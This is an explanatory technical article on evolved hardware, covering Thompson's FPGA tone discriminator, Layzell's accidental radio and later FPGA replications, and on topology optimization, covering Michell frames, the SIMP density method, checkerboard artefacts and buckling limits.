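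Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heat raised the frequency at which the output switched, and cold lowered it. When the chip was hot, the output occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment during the 10 kilohertz tone. When it was cold, the output jumped briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kilohertz tone. The circuit worked perfectly only across the 10-degree range the chip had been through during the search.

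Thompson was not surprised that temperature affected the circuit, because it could keep time only by the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature. But this sensitivity is a serious fault in a practical device. Davidson gives −20 to 80 °C as the usual operating range for a microprocessor, and points out that a circuit with its own temperature control would no longer be cheap or economical with power.

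Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between cells, even on one chip, in their delays and in the electric charge they can hold. To test whether the circuit relied on the exact cells it had evolved on, Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7 per cent of its score.

That sounds mild, but Davidson describes the same result as an unreliable circuit. Both descriptions can be right, because the score depends on the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. If the output were perfect for one tone but wrong 7 per cent of the time for the other, the score would fall by about 7 per cent. The circuit would still separate the tones very well on average, but a device that needed a steady voltage would keep receiving false signals.

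Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position. After 100 more generations there, the search restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this newer population back to the original corner, the best circuit got worse again, but a different member worked perfectly.

He later found that the circuit also performed less well on another chip of the same model, though it did not fail completely. The quick recovery within the first chip suggests that the basic method of telling the tones apart could work in more than one place, and that the search had tuned it to the cells it happened to occupy. He proposed to prevent such tuning by scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

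The search scored the circuits accurately, but it tested them all in the same position on the same chip, and the temperature varied only with the room's. A circuit that relied on a particular position, chip or temperature range therefore scored no lower for it.

### A timer that stands still

At first Thompson could only guess how the circuit worked. He told Davidson that the feedback loops probably made delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original, but said he didn't "have the faintest idea how it works". The mechanism he proposed resembled the beating that explained his simulated oscillator. He and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, then spent considerable effort analyzing the tone circuit, and by 1999 they had shown that the guess was wrong.

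They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. Its three parts, which they called A, B and C, all contained loops, which make a circuit without a clock hard to predict. But many of the gates had an input that could override the others. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever one of its inputs is 1, regardless of the other. When the tone went high, a cascade of such gates broke every loop in A and B within 20 nanoseconds. The one remaining loop, in part C, held the output and also settled to a constant value.

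So for nearly all of each high pulse, the circuit was doing nothing. Yet its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

Thompson and Layzell found that the output only ever changed just after the input fell from high to low. They also found that the circuit responded correctly to a single pulse, although it hadn't been evolved to do so. Within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output went high if the pulse was short and low if it was long. The length of the gap between pulses didn't matter as long as it was at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore sorted individual pulses into short ones of about 50 microseconds and long ones of about 500, and didn't need to follow a tone.

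It is hard to believe that a circuit can measure time while nothing in it is changing, so the researchers looked for hidden activity in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes upset the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still sorting pulses correctly, and saw no activity. Very short stray pulses, or glitches, might have been travelling round the loops too fast to show up at the pin, so they built a glitch detector from two cells of the same chip, but it found none.

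A digital simulation of the circuit never told the pulses apart, even with varied delays and added stray capacitance. Neither did a copy built from separate chips, although its parts were chosen to imitate how the FPGA makes its gates and its relative delays were meant to match. Both confirmed that the circuit should go quiet during a pulse. Together, these results suggest that the timing depended on something in the FPGA's physical construction that the logic diagram doesn't show.

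Thompson and Layzell found another clue in the record of the search, in the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and afterwards oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

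In the final circuit, part A behaves similarly. When the pulse ends, A can oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of its oscillation depend on the pulse's length. B and C convert this brief difference into a high or low signal, which C's loop holds until the next pulse ends. Thompson and Layzell understood these later steps well enough to reproduce them in simulation.

This also explains the grey cells. B and C must receive A's signals with just the right delays, and every grey cell lies on or beside the path of those signals. When Thompson and Layzell changed the delays in the simulation, the effect was similar to that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells evidently fine-tune the delays, though it is uncertain whether they do this through the power wiring or in some other way.

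Thompson and Layzell still could not explain how the length of a pulse affected the state in which A began to oscillate. They ruled out glitches, beating, heat from the circuit's own activity, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. In a later summary, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell still say only that the cause was possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of neighbouring parts of a chip to store charge.

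The analysis had practical value even though it left the circuit's timing mechanism unexplained. A circuit full of loops might run properly for hours and then suddenly change its behaviour, which a five-second test would not reveal. But each high pulse forces this circuit back into the same stable logic state, so errors have little chance to build up. Thompson and Layzell therefore concluded that such a change was highly unlikely.

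### How the story grew

Popular accounts exaggerate how strange and fragile the circuit was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that it had 37 working gates, five of them unconnected to the rest. It adds that disabling any one of the five stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart, and that these gates most likely acted through "magnetic flux".

The figure of 37 cells probably comes from Davidson, who counted 32 essential cells and another five that were unconnected. Thompson's paper and Taubes both give a total of 32, including the unconnected cells. Davidson also wrote that the circuit stopped working without those five. According to Thompson, only one of them had a severe effect when disabled, and disabling the ones in the corner caused small faults.

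The popular magnetic explanation has some basis in what Thompson said at the time, but it combines two separate puzzles and treats them as solved. One is how the grey cells affect the circuit. Thompson had listed electromagnetic coupling as one possibility, and Taubes, who interviewed him before the full analysis, called it the most likely. But these cells only adjust the delays. The other puzzle is how the circuit measures the pulse, and the leading guess there is stored charge.

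Taubes seems to be an early source for the claim that the circuit failed completely on other chips. He wrote that Thompson's circuits wouldn't work after a change of a few degrees, or on an apparently identical chip. Both claims are too strong for the tone discriminator, though he was describing several circuits and some of the others may have done worse. Lehman and colleagues also write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which is true if "worked" means "worked perfectly". Damn Interesting is more accurate than Taubes about other chips, saying only that the circuit was unreliable on them.

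### A radio in place of an oscillator

Thompson's other circuits had hidden dependences too. Taubes reports that the personal computer running the genetic algorithm affected some of them. During a public demonstration, Thompson slightly changed the computer's program, and the evolved circuit failed.

Layzell got even stranger results when he tried to evolve oscillators. He had built a board on which a computer could connect plug-in components through a grid of electronic switches. He put ten transistors on the board and ran a search for a circuit that produced a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. Designers normally set such a frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell wanted a circuit without capacitors.

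Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone gave the search nothing to improve. Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, and half of his 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Like Thompson's circuit, these depended on the particular components they used. When he replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation didn't oscillate, even though it included all the expected stray capacitance.

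Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency wandered. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch, which had an extremely high resistance. The output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close, and it stayed up until the hand went away or the person touched something earthed.

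Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, and they reasonably present the radio as a rare example of a device that acquired a sense its builder had not planned. But Layzell had wanted an oscillator, and the radio was worthless as one. It produced no signal of its own and would presumably have scored badly with the neighbouring computers switched off. Unlike the tone discriminator, which did its job under narrow conditions, the radio scored well without doing its job, because the scoring did not require a circuit to generate its own signal.

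Even some circuits that did work depended on laboratory equipment. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with. The oscilloscope had been giving current a path to 0 volts. He checked this by simulating a circuit with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, and it worked. Unlike in Thompson's case, once Layzell knew what the missing part was, he could add it to the model.

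Other oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The power supply had filters to block such disturbances, but evidently a tiny jolt got through. When Layzell reloaded the circuit, it started only if the computer set the switches in the original order, but it then ran whether the iron was on or off. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed an initial electric charge that only that order left behind.

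Nobody would think to include the order of the switches or a soldering iron in a simulation. These stayed the same from test to test during the search, so their effect didn't show in the scores. Layzell found this out only when something changed by accident.

The idea of training a physical system to distinguish sounds is older than programmable chips. In 1958 the British researcher Gordon Pask demonstrated devices made of platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Current made iron threads grow between the electrodes, and unused threads dissolved. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. Bird and Layzell report that he trained one such dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz tone. *Evolution in Materio*, which describes a search for useful computation in the physics of a material, includes a looser version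 of Thompson's experiment, with tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

### Repeating it on modern chips

For a long time, researchers could not easily repeat Thompson's work on a new FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) attribute this to Xilinx soon discontinuing his chip. Manufacturers also began to encrypt their configuration bits or keep their meaning secret, so researchers could no longer tell which bits controlled what. Others in the field attribute the decline of such work to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Thompson needed two weeks to evolve one small circuit, which suggests that those problems were real too.

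Such experiments became possible again in 2015, when engineers outside Lattice published the configuration format of its iCE40, a cheap modern chip. Whitley and colleagues first checked how much nominally identical copies of the chip differ. They designed a simple ring of cells by hand, with no clock, and loaded it onto four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent. This shows that a circuit without a clock can vary from chip to chip even when a person designed it.

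They then evolved an oscillator from 96 of the chip's logic blocks. The score was one divided by the difference between the target frequency and the number of pulses counted in a second. The best circuit reached the maximum score within about 75 generations, but over a longer period its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 hertz. Because the score was based on a single one-second count, the best result may have been partly due to luck.

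On other chips the oscillator did much worse than Thompson's circuit. Two of the three new chips gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kilohertz, a completely different frequency. The popular story of a circuit that stops working when moved to another chip therefore fits this oscillator better than it fits the tone discriminator. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose enormously and then the output dropped to 0 volts. The circuit recovered after it cooled. When they chilled the chip to 7 °C, it produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up again. This temperature range was far wider than the one Thompson produced with a light bulb and open windows, so the two sets of temperature results are not directly comparable.

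In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) described one, also on an iCE40. This project reproduced the structure of Thompson's old chip on the modern one and repeated his experiment. It could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier attempts, which helps when a search may need hundreds of thousands of tests. The success makes it unlikely that Thompson's result depended on one unusual pre-release chip, although a circuit on such different silicon may keep time differently.

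## Why do topology-optimized parts look like bone, and in what sense are they optimal?

The curves and branches of a topology-optimized part are much easier to explain than Thompson's circuit. They follow from rules about where material is most useful, and engineers worked out some of these rules by hand long before computers could apply them. A simple wall bracket illustrates the rules.

### Two bars and a wall

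Two straight bars hold up a load P at a distance L from a wall. Both run from the load to the wall, one at an angle t above the horizontal and the other at the same angle below it. Every joint is a hinge, so the load stretches the upper bar and squeezes the lower one.

The vertical parts of the two forces must add up to P, so each bar carries P/(2 sin t). If the material can safely take a stress s (force per unit of cross-section), each bar needs a cross-section of P/(2s sin t). Each bar is L/cos t long. Multiplying length by cross-section and counting both bars gives the volume of material:

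V = 2PL / (s sin 2t)

Steeper bars can be thinner but have to be longer. The bars use the least material at 45 degrees, where sin 2t reaches its maximum of 1. For a load of 1,000 newtons one metre from the wall, and a stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre, they need 20 cubic centimetres of material at 45 degrees, 23.1 at 30 degrees (about 15 per cent more) and 58.5 at 10 degrees.

Michell (1904), in *The Limits of Economy of Material in Frame-structures*, published a test that can show whether a cleverer frame with more bars would need less material. Suppose the whole space around the frame deforms very slightly, so that no line in it stretches or shrinks by more than a small fraction ε of its length. The load also moves, doing work W, which is the same for every frame. Each bar can absorb at most ε times its force times its length. The sum of force times length over all the bars therefore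 can't be less than W/ε, and dividing by the allowable stress s gives a minimum volume. A frame reaches this minimum if every tension bar stretches, and every compression bar shrinks, by exactly the fraction ε.

For the bracket, let every point sink by 2ε times its distance from the wall. Lines at 45 degrees then change length by the fraction ε, and no line changes by more. The load sinks by 2εL and does 2εPL of work, so any frame needs a volume of at least 2PL/s. The two bars at 45 degrees have exactly this volume, so no frame can use less material.

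### Why good frames branch and curve

Two bars are enough only if the wall extends a distance L above and below the load. When the supports are elsewhere, the best frame usually has more members.

In one of Michell's examples, a load F sits midway between two supports, each a distance a away, and the frame must stay on one side of the line between them. The simplest frame, a triangle with two rafters, a tie between the supports and a hanger from the peak to the load, needs a volume of at best 4Fa/s. Replacing the rafters with an arch of four straight pieces, and running a bar from each of its corners to the load, reduces this to 3.31Fa/s. An arch of eight pieces reduces it to 3.18Fa/s. Michell's ideal frame, a semicircle with infinitely many spokes, needs πFa/s, or about 3.14Fa/s, so most of the saving comes from the first few added bars.

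If the frame can use both sides of the line, the ideal volume falls to about 2.57Fa/s. The one-sided frame needs 22 per cent more material only because its space is limited.

In many of Michell's frames, tension members cross compression members at right angles, because the directions of greatest stretching and greatest shrinking in his imagined deformation are perpendicular. The members often curve, and a curved member needs others to hold its shape, as a wheel's rim needs spokes. For a load held by a small circular support some distance away, Michell's best frame consists of two families of spirals that cross at right angles.

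A real frame can't have infinitely many bars, and Olbermann (2017), in *Michell trusses in two dimensions as a Gamma-limit of optimal design problems*, notes that Michell already knew his problem had no exact solution in general. Finding a good approximation with a limited number of bars is still a research problem. Masada, Hayakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Michell-Prager type truss structures constructed from integrable discrete power function and discrete logarithmic function*, based frames on grids that mathematicians had devised for other purposes. When they let an optimizer move the joints of one cantilever (a structure held at one end), the sum of force times length fell by only about 0.35 per cent, so the original grid was already close to the best arrangement of those bars.

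### The density method, step by step

Michell's test can confirm that a frame is ideal but doesn't produce one. The usual computer method starts with a block of space and calculates which parts to fill. *Efficient topology optimization in MATLAB using 88 lines of code* (Andreassen, Clausen and colleagues, 2010) provides a complete program for doing this in two dimensions.

The user specifies the loads, the supports and the fraction f of the space that material may fill. The program builds a finite element model, which divides the space into N small elements and solves for their deformation under load. Each element e has a density x_e between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), which determines its stiffness:

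E_e = Emin + x_e^p (E0 − Emin)

E_e is the element's Young's modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists stretching, and E0 is the modulus of the solid material. Emin is a tiny stiffness given to empty elements because the equations would break down if it were zero. The exponent p, usually 3, penalizes intermediate densities. At p = 3, an element of half density uses half the material but has only about an eighth of the stiffness. Two half-dense strips side by side are then a quarter as stiff as one solid strip next to a gap, so filling some elements and emptying others makes a stiffer part from the same amount of material. Engineers call this scheme SIMP, for solid isotropic material with penalization.

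The program next solves the equation KU = F, where F lists the forces, U lists the resulting displacements of the elements' corners, and K is a matrix describing the stiffness of the whole structure. It then uses the displacements to calculate the compliance, c, which is the work done by the loads as the structure deforms. A lower compliance means a stiffer structure.

c = UᵀKU = sum over all elements of E_e u_eᵀ k0 u_e

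Here u_e is the list of displacements of one element's corners, and k0 is the stiffness matrix of an element whose Young's modulus is 1. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. The program looks for the densities that minimize c while keeping V(x)/V0 = f, where V(x) is the volume of material and V0 is the volume of the whole space.

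To improve the design, the program needs each element's sensitivity, which is how much the compliance would change if that element became slightly denser:

∂c/∂x_e = −p x_e^(p−1) (E0 − Emin) u_eᵀ k0 u_e

The minus sign means that adding material never makes the structure less stiff. The formula uses only displacements that the program has already found, so one simulation gives the sensitivities of all the elements. The adjoint method normally requires a second simulation, but here it would only repeat the first with the sign changed.

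The program then compares each element's benefit with its cost in material:

B_e = −(∂c/∂x_e) / (λ ∂V/∂x_e)

The term ∂V/∂x_e is the extra volume that a denser element would use, and λ is a single number that the program adjusts until the total volume is right. The program multiplies each density by the square root of B_e. An element with a density of 0.5 rises to 0.6 if its B_e is 1.44 and falls to 0.4 if its B_e is 0.64. A move limit, m, caps the change in one round, and densities must stay between 0 and 1.

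A filter blends each element with its neighbours. One version replaces each density with a weighted average:

filtered x_e = (sum of H_ei x_i) / (sum of H_ei), where H_ei = max(0, r − distance from e to i)

The sums cover every element i whose centre lies within the filter radius r of element e's centre. H_ei is element i's weight, which is larger for closer elements. In this version, the filtered densities determine stiffness and volume. Another version averages the sensitivities instead. Without a filter, the solution can fill with checkerboard patterns, which are a numerical artefact.

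The program repeats the simulation, the update and the filtering until the densities almost stop changing. Zuidberg Dos Martires and Assis da Silva (2026), in *Sliced Tensor Operators for Large-Scale Topology Optimization*, ran a standard beam problem with 4,800 elements, which took 452 rounds. The result still had many intermediate densities, scoring 24 per cent on a scale where 0 means every element is solid or empty and 100 means every element is at half density. Someone therefore has to decide where the part's surface lies. For their three-dimensional designs, the two researchers drew it where the density was 0.5.

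### Bars, sheets and real bone

The density method adds material where elements deform a lot for their density and removes it where they deform little. Material therefore gathers along the paths between loads and supports. The paths branch and curve for the reasons Michell found, even though the method isn't programmed to imitate bones or his frames. Olbermann proved that in two dimensions, minimizing compliance becomes a version of Michell's problem as the amount of material approaches zero.

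People had long suspected that bone follows a similar rule, because its fine struts line up with the main directions of stress. But Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen (2016) argue in *On the (non-)optimality of Michell structures* that an open network of struts is usually far less stiff than the best structure made from the same amount of material. The stiffest structures are sheets of varying thickness or closed shells.

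They tested this in two dimensions by setting p to 1, which removes the penalty on intermediate densities. The density of an element can then represent the thickness of a flat sheet. When material could fill an eighth of the space, a cantilever made of bars was 30 per cent more compliant than the sheet. When it could fill half the space, the difference was 12 per cent.

Element size had a similar effect in three dimensions. Sigmund and colleagues optimized the same cantilever with about 2,000 elements and with about 440,000. The coarse version looked like a truss, while the fine one was made of sheets, because a large element can't represent a thin sheet. The coarse design was 34 per cent more compliant with the same amount of material.

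They also returned to one of Michell's own examples, a ball-shaped lattice that transmits a twist from one end to the other. With fine elements and no minimum thickness, the optimizer produced a closed shell instead of a lattice. For a material that narrows about as much as steel when stretched (a Poisson's ratio of 0.3), the shell was 39 per cent stiffer than theory predicts for Michell's lattice. For a rod under a pure twist, the optimizer produced a plain tube, a conventional design. It produced a more exotic frame only when the researchers imposed a minimum thickness, and that frame twisted 78 per cent more than the tube.

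The bone-like look often comes from large elements or a limit on thin features. Such a limit can be sensible, since very thin sheets are hard to make and may buckle, but the resulting frame is then optimal only among designs that meet the limit.

Stiffness alone doesn't explain why bone is mostly open. Sigmund and colleagues describe earlier work in which Sigmund optimized small repeating blocks of material to resist squeezing from all sides. The best blocks always had closed walls. They became open only when he also required them to let something flow through, as bone must for nutrients. This requirement reduced the achievable stiffness by up to 57 per cent.

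Designers can also produce a bone-like interior directly by adding a rule that limits how much material may collect around any point. *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision* (Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro, 2026) uses such a rule, and in one test case the limit is about 60 per cent of the space within six elements of a point. The optimizer then can't build a few thick members, so it spreads the material through a porous interior.

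### Optimal for which problem?

The design is also optimal only for the loads the user describes. If the load on the wall bracket pulled straight outward instead of hanging down, a single horizontal bar would be enough, with a volume of PL/s, half that of the two sloping bars. But under a hanging load, that bar would swing down on its hinge. If a real bracket will face both loads, the user has to specify both. NASA's team had the same problem when ST5 changed orbit.

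The result also depends on how the supports and the material are modeled. A support that is rigid in the model may give slightly in use. The standard method assumes that the material is equally stiff in every direction, which may not be true of printed metal.

Whether a part is optimal also depends on the goal. Minimizing compliance makes a part stiff, but doesn't ensure that the stress stays below a safe limit or that the part resists buckling and fatigue. Engineers have to add those requirements or check them separately. Pedrini and colleagues' program can impose a stress limit. It can also allow for manufacturing errors by considering three versions of a part, one slightly too thin, one as intended and one slightly too thick, and improving whichever performs worst. The ST5 team took much the same precaution against badly bent wire.

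Even for the stated problem, the program may not find the best design. With p = 1, the flat-sheet problem is convex, so a search that keeps improving the design can't get stuck at an inferior one. Raising p to get solid and empty regions removes that guarantee, and the search can settle on a local optimum, a layout that no small change improves although a very different layout would be better. Sigmund and colleagues started at p = 1 and raised it by 0.2 every 50 rounds until it reached 4, which makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee the best one. They complain that "optimal" is "grossly overused" in this field, which seems fair.

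Some runs don't even reach a local optimum. Zuidberg Dos Martires and Assis da Silva also optimized larger versions of their beam with 3 million and 9.7 million elements. Both runs reached the limit of 10,000 rounds without meeting either stopping condition, and the researchers warn against treating the layouts as final.

### A wing with a billion elements

Thin sheets are especially hard to model in large structures. An aircraft wing is tens of metres long, but some of its parts are only millimetres thick, so a model that can represent them needs an enormous number of elements. Aage, Andreassen and colleagues (2017), in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design*, used a supercomputer to optimize the inside of a full-size wing, like that of a Boeing 777, in a model with 1.1 billion elements. That was more than a hundred times the highest resolution previously reported.

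Conventional wings have long spars running from the body to the tip, with mostly straight ribs across them. The optimized wing had curved and diagonal ribs, and details ranging in size from tens of metres to millimetres. Aage and colleagues found it remarkably similar to natural bone structures such as those in birds' beaks, although nobody had told the program to imitate a bird.

They estimated that the design would make the wing 2 to 5 per cent lighter than current wings, saving about 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. Such a modest reduction is believable because manufacturers have been refining wings for decades. But it has only been calculated, and it is small enough that joints, access for inspection or thicker walls for manufacturing could add back much of the mass saved.

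There is no known report of anyone building the wing. Aage told Cosmos, in *Looking to improve aeroplanes, computer designs bird wing*, that it "would be very hard to construct with current technologies". He hoped that features like the curved and diagonal ribs would give structural engineers new ideas. That is probably the best use for such a design, since an engineer could try a curved rib without reproducing the whole billion-element design.

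### Recent large designs

The wing's resolution still appears to be near the record. In November 2026, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Assis da Silva named only the wing and a 2020 design for a very long suspension bridge as examples at that scale. The biggest change is in the computing power required. They optimized a cantilever with 268 million elements on a single data-centre graphics processor, completing 50 rounds in about 24.5 minutes.

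They also tried a 128-million-element problem that Wang and colleagues had published in 2025 with a program designed to fit it on a desktop computer. Wang's program took almost 33 hours for 50 rounds on 32 processor cores. The new one took just under eight hours on the same cores and eight minutes on the graphics processor, so much of the speedup comes from the hardware. Pedrini and colleagues handled 33.5 million elements on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 seconds a round.

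In *Towards Quantum Accelerated Large-scale Topology Optimization* (2025), the program designed bridges by choosing among several materials as well as deciding where to put them. The largest bridge had over 10 million elements and more than 50 million design variables. The program could not change the road plate on top, which was steel in every case.

### Topology optimization and "generative design"

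Topology optimization is a mathematical problem, and a run normally gives one layout for one set of requirements. "Generative design", which design software companies often advertise, is a looser commercial term. It usually means software that produces many candidate parts, often for different materials and manufacturing methods, and lets an engineer compare their weight and cost. Many of these products compute the candidates with topology optimization or a closely related method. The term doesn't imply that the software uses a language model or learned from earlier designs, although some products may do so.

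In either case, the computed shape is often only a draft. In *Design optimization and validation for additive manufacturing*, Gökdağ, İzgü and colleagues (2022) optimized an aluminium bracket for a satellite, with limits on stress and a minimum thickness for its members. They then redesigned the bracket themselves, using the optimizer's output as a reference, and checked it with further structural analysis before printing it in metal. The redesigned bracket was 25 per cent lighter than the existing one and passed its qualification tests.

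## When were doubts about optimized structures right, and what did load tests show?

An engineer who distrusts an optimized bracket may suspect that a fault in the calculation produced its shape, or that it will fail under conditions the calculation left out. Both suspicions have sometimes been right, and much of the evidence comes from the people who develop the optimization methods. Built parts have mostly done well in load tests, but engineers had usually corrected the known faults and redrawn the shape before the tests.

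### Checkerboards

Early optimized designs often had patches in which solid and empty elements alternated in a checkerboard pattern. Sigmund and Petersson recall in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998) that researchers once believed these patches were some kind of optimal fine structure. In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund compared the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the calculation overstated the checkerboard's stiffness, so anyone who had suspected a computing error was right.

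The error comes from the simplest square elements, for which the program calculates displacements only at the four corners and assumes that the edges stay straight. Two solid squares that meet at a corner share that corner's displacement, so in the model one can pull on the other. Real squares would touch only at a point, with no area to carry the force.

If a large checkerboard stretches evenly in the model, the forces from the two solid squares at each corner cancel, so every solid square behaves as it would inside a solid sheet. Half the squares are solid, so the modeled checkerboard has half the sheet's stiffness, the most that half the material could provide. The same material spread evenly at half density would have only an eighth of the sheet's stiffness, because of the usual penalty on intermediate densities (p = 3). The checkerboard therefore appears four times as stiff for the same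 weight, and the program selects it.

Elements with eight or nine calculation points mostly prevent the pattern, but they take much more computing. In the density method they also need a weak penalty. In one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples, p had to stay below 2.29. Filtering the sensitivities takes less computing and is very effective. Sigmund and Petersson warn against simply smoothing the final picture, as many commercial programs did automatically, because this hides the pattern but leaves the false stiffness in the calculation.

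### A finer model, a different part

Sigmund and Petersson also show one beam optimized with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The extra elements produced a much more detailed layout, although ideally they would have given a sharper picture of the same layout.

Neither version was optimal. Adding holes while keeping the volume the same generally makes a structure stiffer, so a more finely divided design can usually beat any given one. The problem therefore has no best solution, much as Michell's ideal frames need infinitely many bars. Smaller elements let the program divide the structure more finely. Other differences between designs are harmless. Under a straight pull, one thick bar is as good as several thin ones with the same total area, so the program may produce either.

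The remedy is to limit the detail. A user can cap the total length of all the edges, or how sharply the density changes from place to place. A filter also works if its radius stays the same when the elements shrink. With a radius of 3 millimetres, smaller elements give smoother edges but can't add very thin members. In 1998, this use of the filter was still a rule of thumb, and Sigmund and Petersson worried that such rules might just produce "pictures that people want to see". Bourdin (2001) justified this use mathematically for the two-dimensional compliance problem. The user must still choose the radius, and a different radius can give a different part.

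### Loads that nobody entered

An optimizer accounts for only the loads the user enters. Even the two-bar wall bracket would swing on its hinges if someone pushed it sideways, because both bars lie in one vertical plane.

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has used commercial generative design software on more than 20 structures for space instruments. He calls the results "evolved structures", although the software uses topology optimization, not mutation and selection. In his slides *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, McClelland (2023) accepts that wrong requirements lead to bad parts, but argues that human designs are no more robust against unplanned loads.

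That is doubtful as a general rule. A conventional bracket often has more material than it needs for its planned loads, and some of the excess may help it carry an unplanned one. An optimizer removes that excess. McClelland's parts may still do well, because they have to be so stiff that the stresses in them are low. A fair test would apply the same unplanned load to an optimized part and a conventional one.

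Goddard tries to plan for more of the loads its structures will face. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* recommends standard launch loads for early designs, applied separately along each of three axes. They range from 68 times the force of gravity for hardware of a kilogram or less to 22 times for hardware of 50 kilograms or more. The software must meet the requirements for every load case. The guide also recommends spare mounting holes, since people often find during assembly that they need to attach wiring or a thermal blanket.

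When one mounting point carries over ten times as much load as another, the program also sometimes leaves the lightly loaded one unconnected to the rest of the part. This error is easy to see. The user can connect the point by hand, or generate the main structure first and then run the program again to add the missing branch.

### Members that buckle

Michell's minimum volume also ignores buckling. A slender member in compression can suddenly bow sideways at a load far below the one that would crush it. For a bar hinged at both ends, Euler's formula gives this buckling load:

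P = π²EI / L²

E is the material's Young's modulus, L is the bar's length, and I measures how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending. For a solid round bar with cross-sectional area A, I = A²/(4π).

The best version of the wall bracket used 20 cubic centimetres of material to hold 1,000 newtons. Each of its bars carries 707 newtons and is 1.41 metres long, but only 3 millimetres thick. If the lower bar were solid aluminium, it would buckle at about 1.4 newtons, a five-hundredth of its load. A solid bar would need about 23 times as much material to carry the full load, although a thin-walled tube could use less.

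The standard density method shares this weakness, because it assumes that the part deforms only slightly and in proportion to the load. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, simulated the consequences for a column three times as tall as it was wide. The optimizer could strengthen or weaken any of 1,504 bars, which were joined by hinges in one version and rigidly in the other.

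Compared with spreading the material evenly, optimizing for stiffness alone reduced the compliance by about 80 per cent in the hinged version and 75 per cent in the rigid one, but it also reduced the buckling load by 84 and 95 per cent respectively. Most of the material had gathered in long, narrow columns near the centre line, so an engineer who thought such a design looked too slender would have been right.

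Ferrari and Sigmund corrected this by requiring the original buckling load. The optimizer moved the columns apart and tied them together, and the compliance rose by only about 2 per cent. Requiring twice the original buckling load raised it by about 5 or 6 per cent.

However, these buckling loads were predictions for a perfect structure. Ferrari and Sigmund pushed the finished columns sideways with a force equal to a thousandth of the main load. The hinged columns failed 10 to 12 per cent below the predicted load, and the one with the higher requirement fell further short. Its foot gave way suddenly. The rigid-jointed columns fell only 1 to 2 per cent short.

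A theory that Koiter began and Budiansky developed explains why a tiny disturbance can matter so much. It describes the load on a structure as it starts to buckle:

load / λ₁ = 1 + αξ + βξ² − Δ/ξ

λ₁ is the predicted buckling load, ξ is how far the structure has buckled, and Δ is the size of the imperfection. The numbers α and β describe how the load changes after buckling begins. For a simple straight column, α is zero and β is positive, so the load keeps rising and a small imperfection does little harm. If the load would fall instead, an imperfect structure collapses early.

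If α is negative and β is zero, an imperfection of size Δ reduces the highest load the structure can reach to 1 − 2√(|α|Δ) times the prediction. When α is −0.4, an imperfection of 0.001 reduces the load by 4 per cent, and one of 0.01 reduces it by 13 per cent. Because the loss is proportional to the square root of the imperfection, making the part a hundred times more accurately reduces the loss only tenfold. Optimization can increase the loss by bringing many members close to buckling at the same load, so that one failure helps to cause another.

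Ferrari and Sigmund therefore added limits on α and β. The new columns had more than 650 active bars, compared with about 140 when stiffness was the only goal. Their buckling loads were nearly four times the original, and they carried more than the predicted load despite the sideways push. But their compliance was higher than the stiffness-only design's, by 20 per cent in the hinged version and 37 per cent in the rigid one. For an L-shaped frame, limiting α raised compliance by about 60 per cent.

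These were two-dimensional simulations, and real columns would have other imperfections. McClelland reports that Goddard has explored buckling limits very little and that its generated parts generally pass the buckling check easily. This is compatible with the simulation results, because a compact bracket has much shorter and thicker members than a column made of slender bars.

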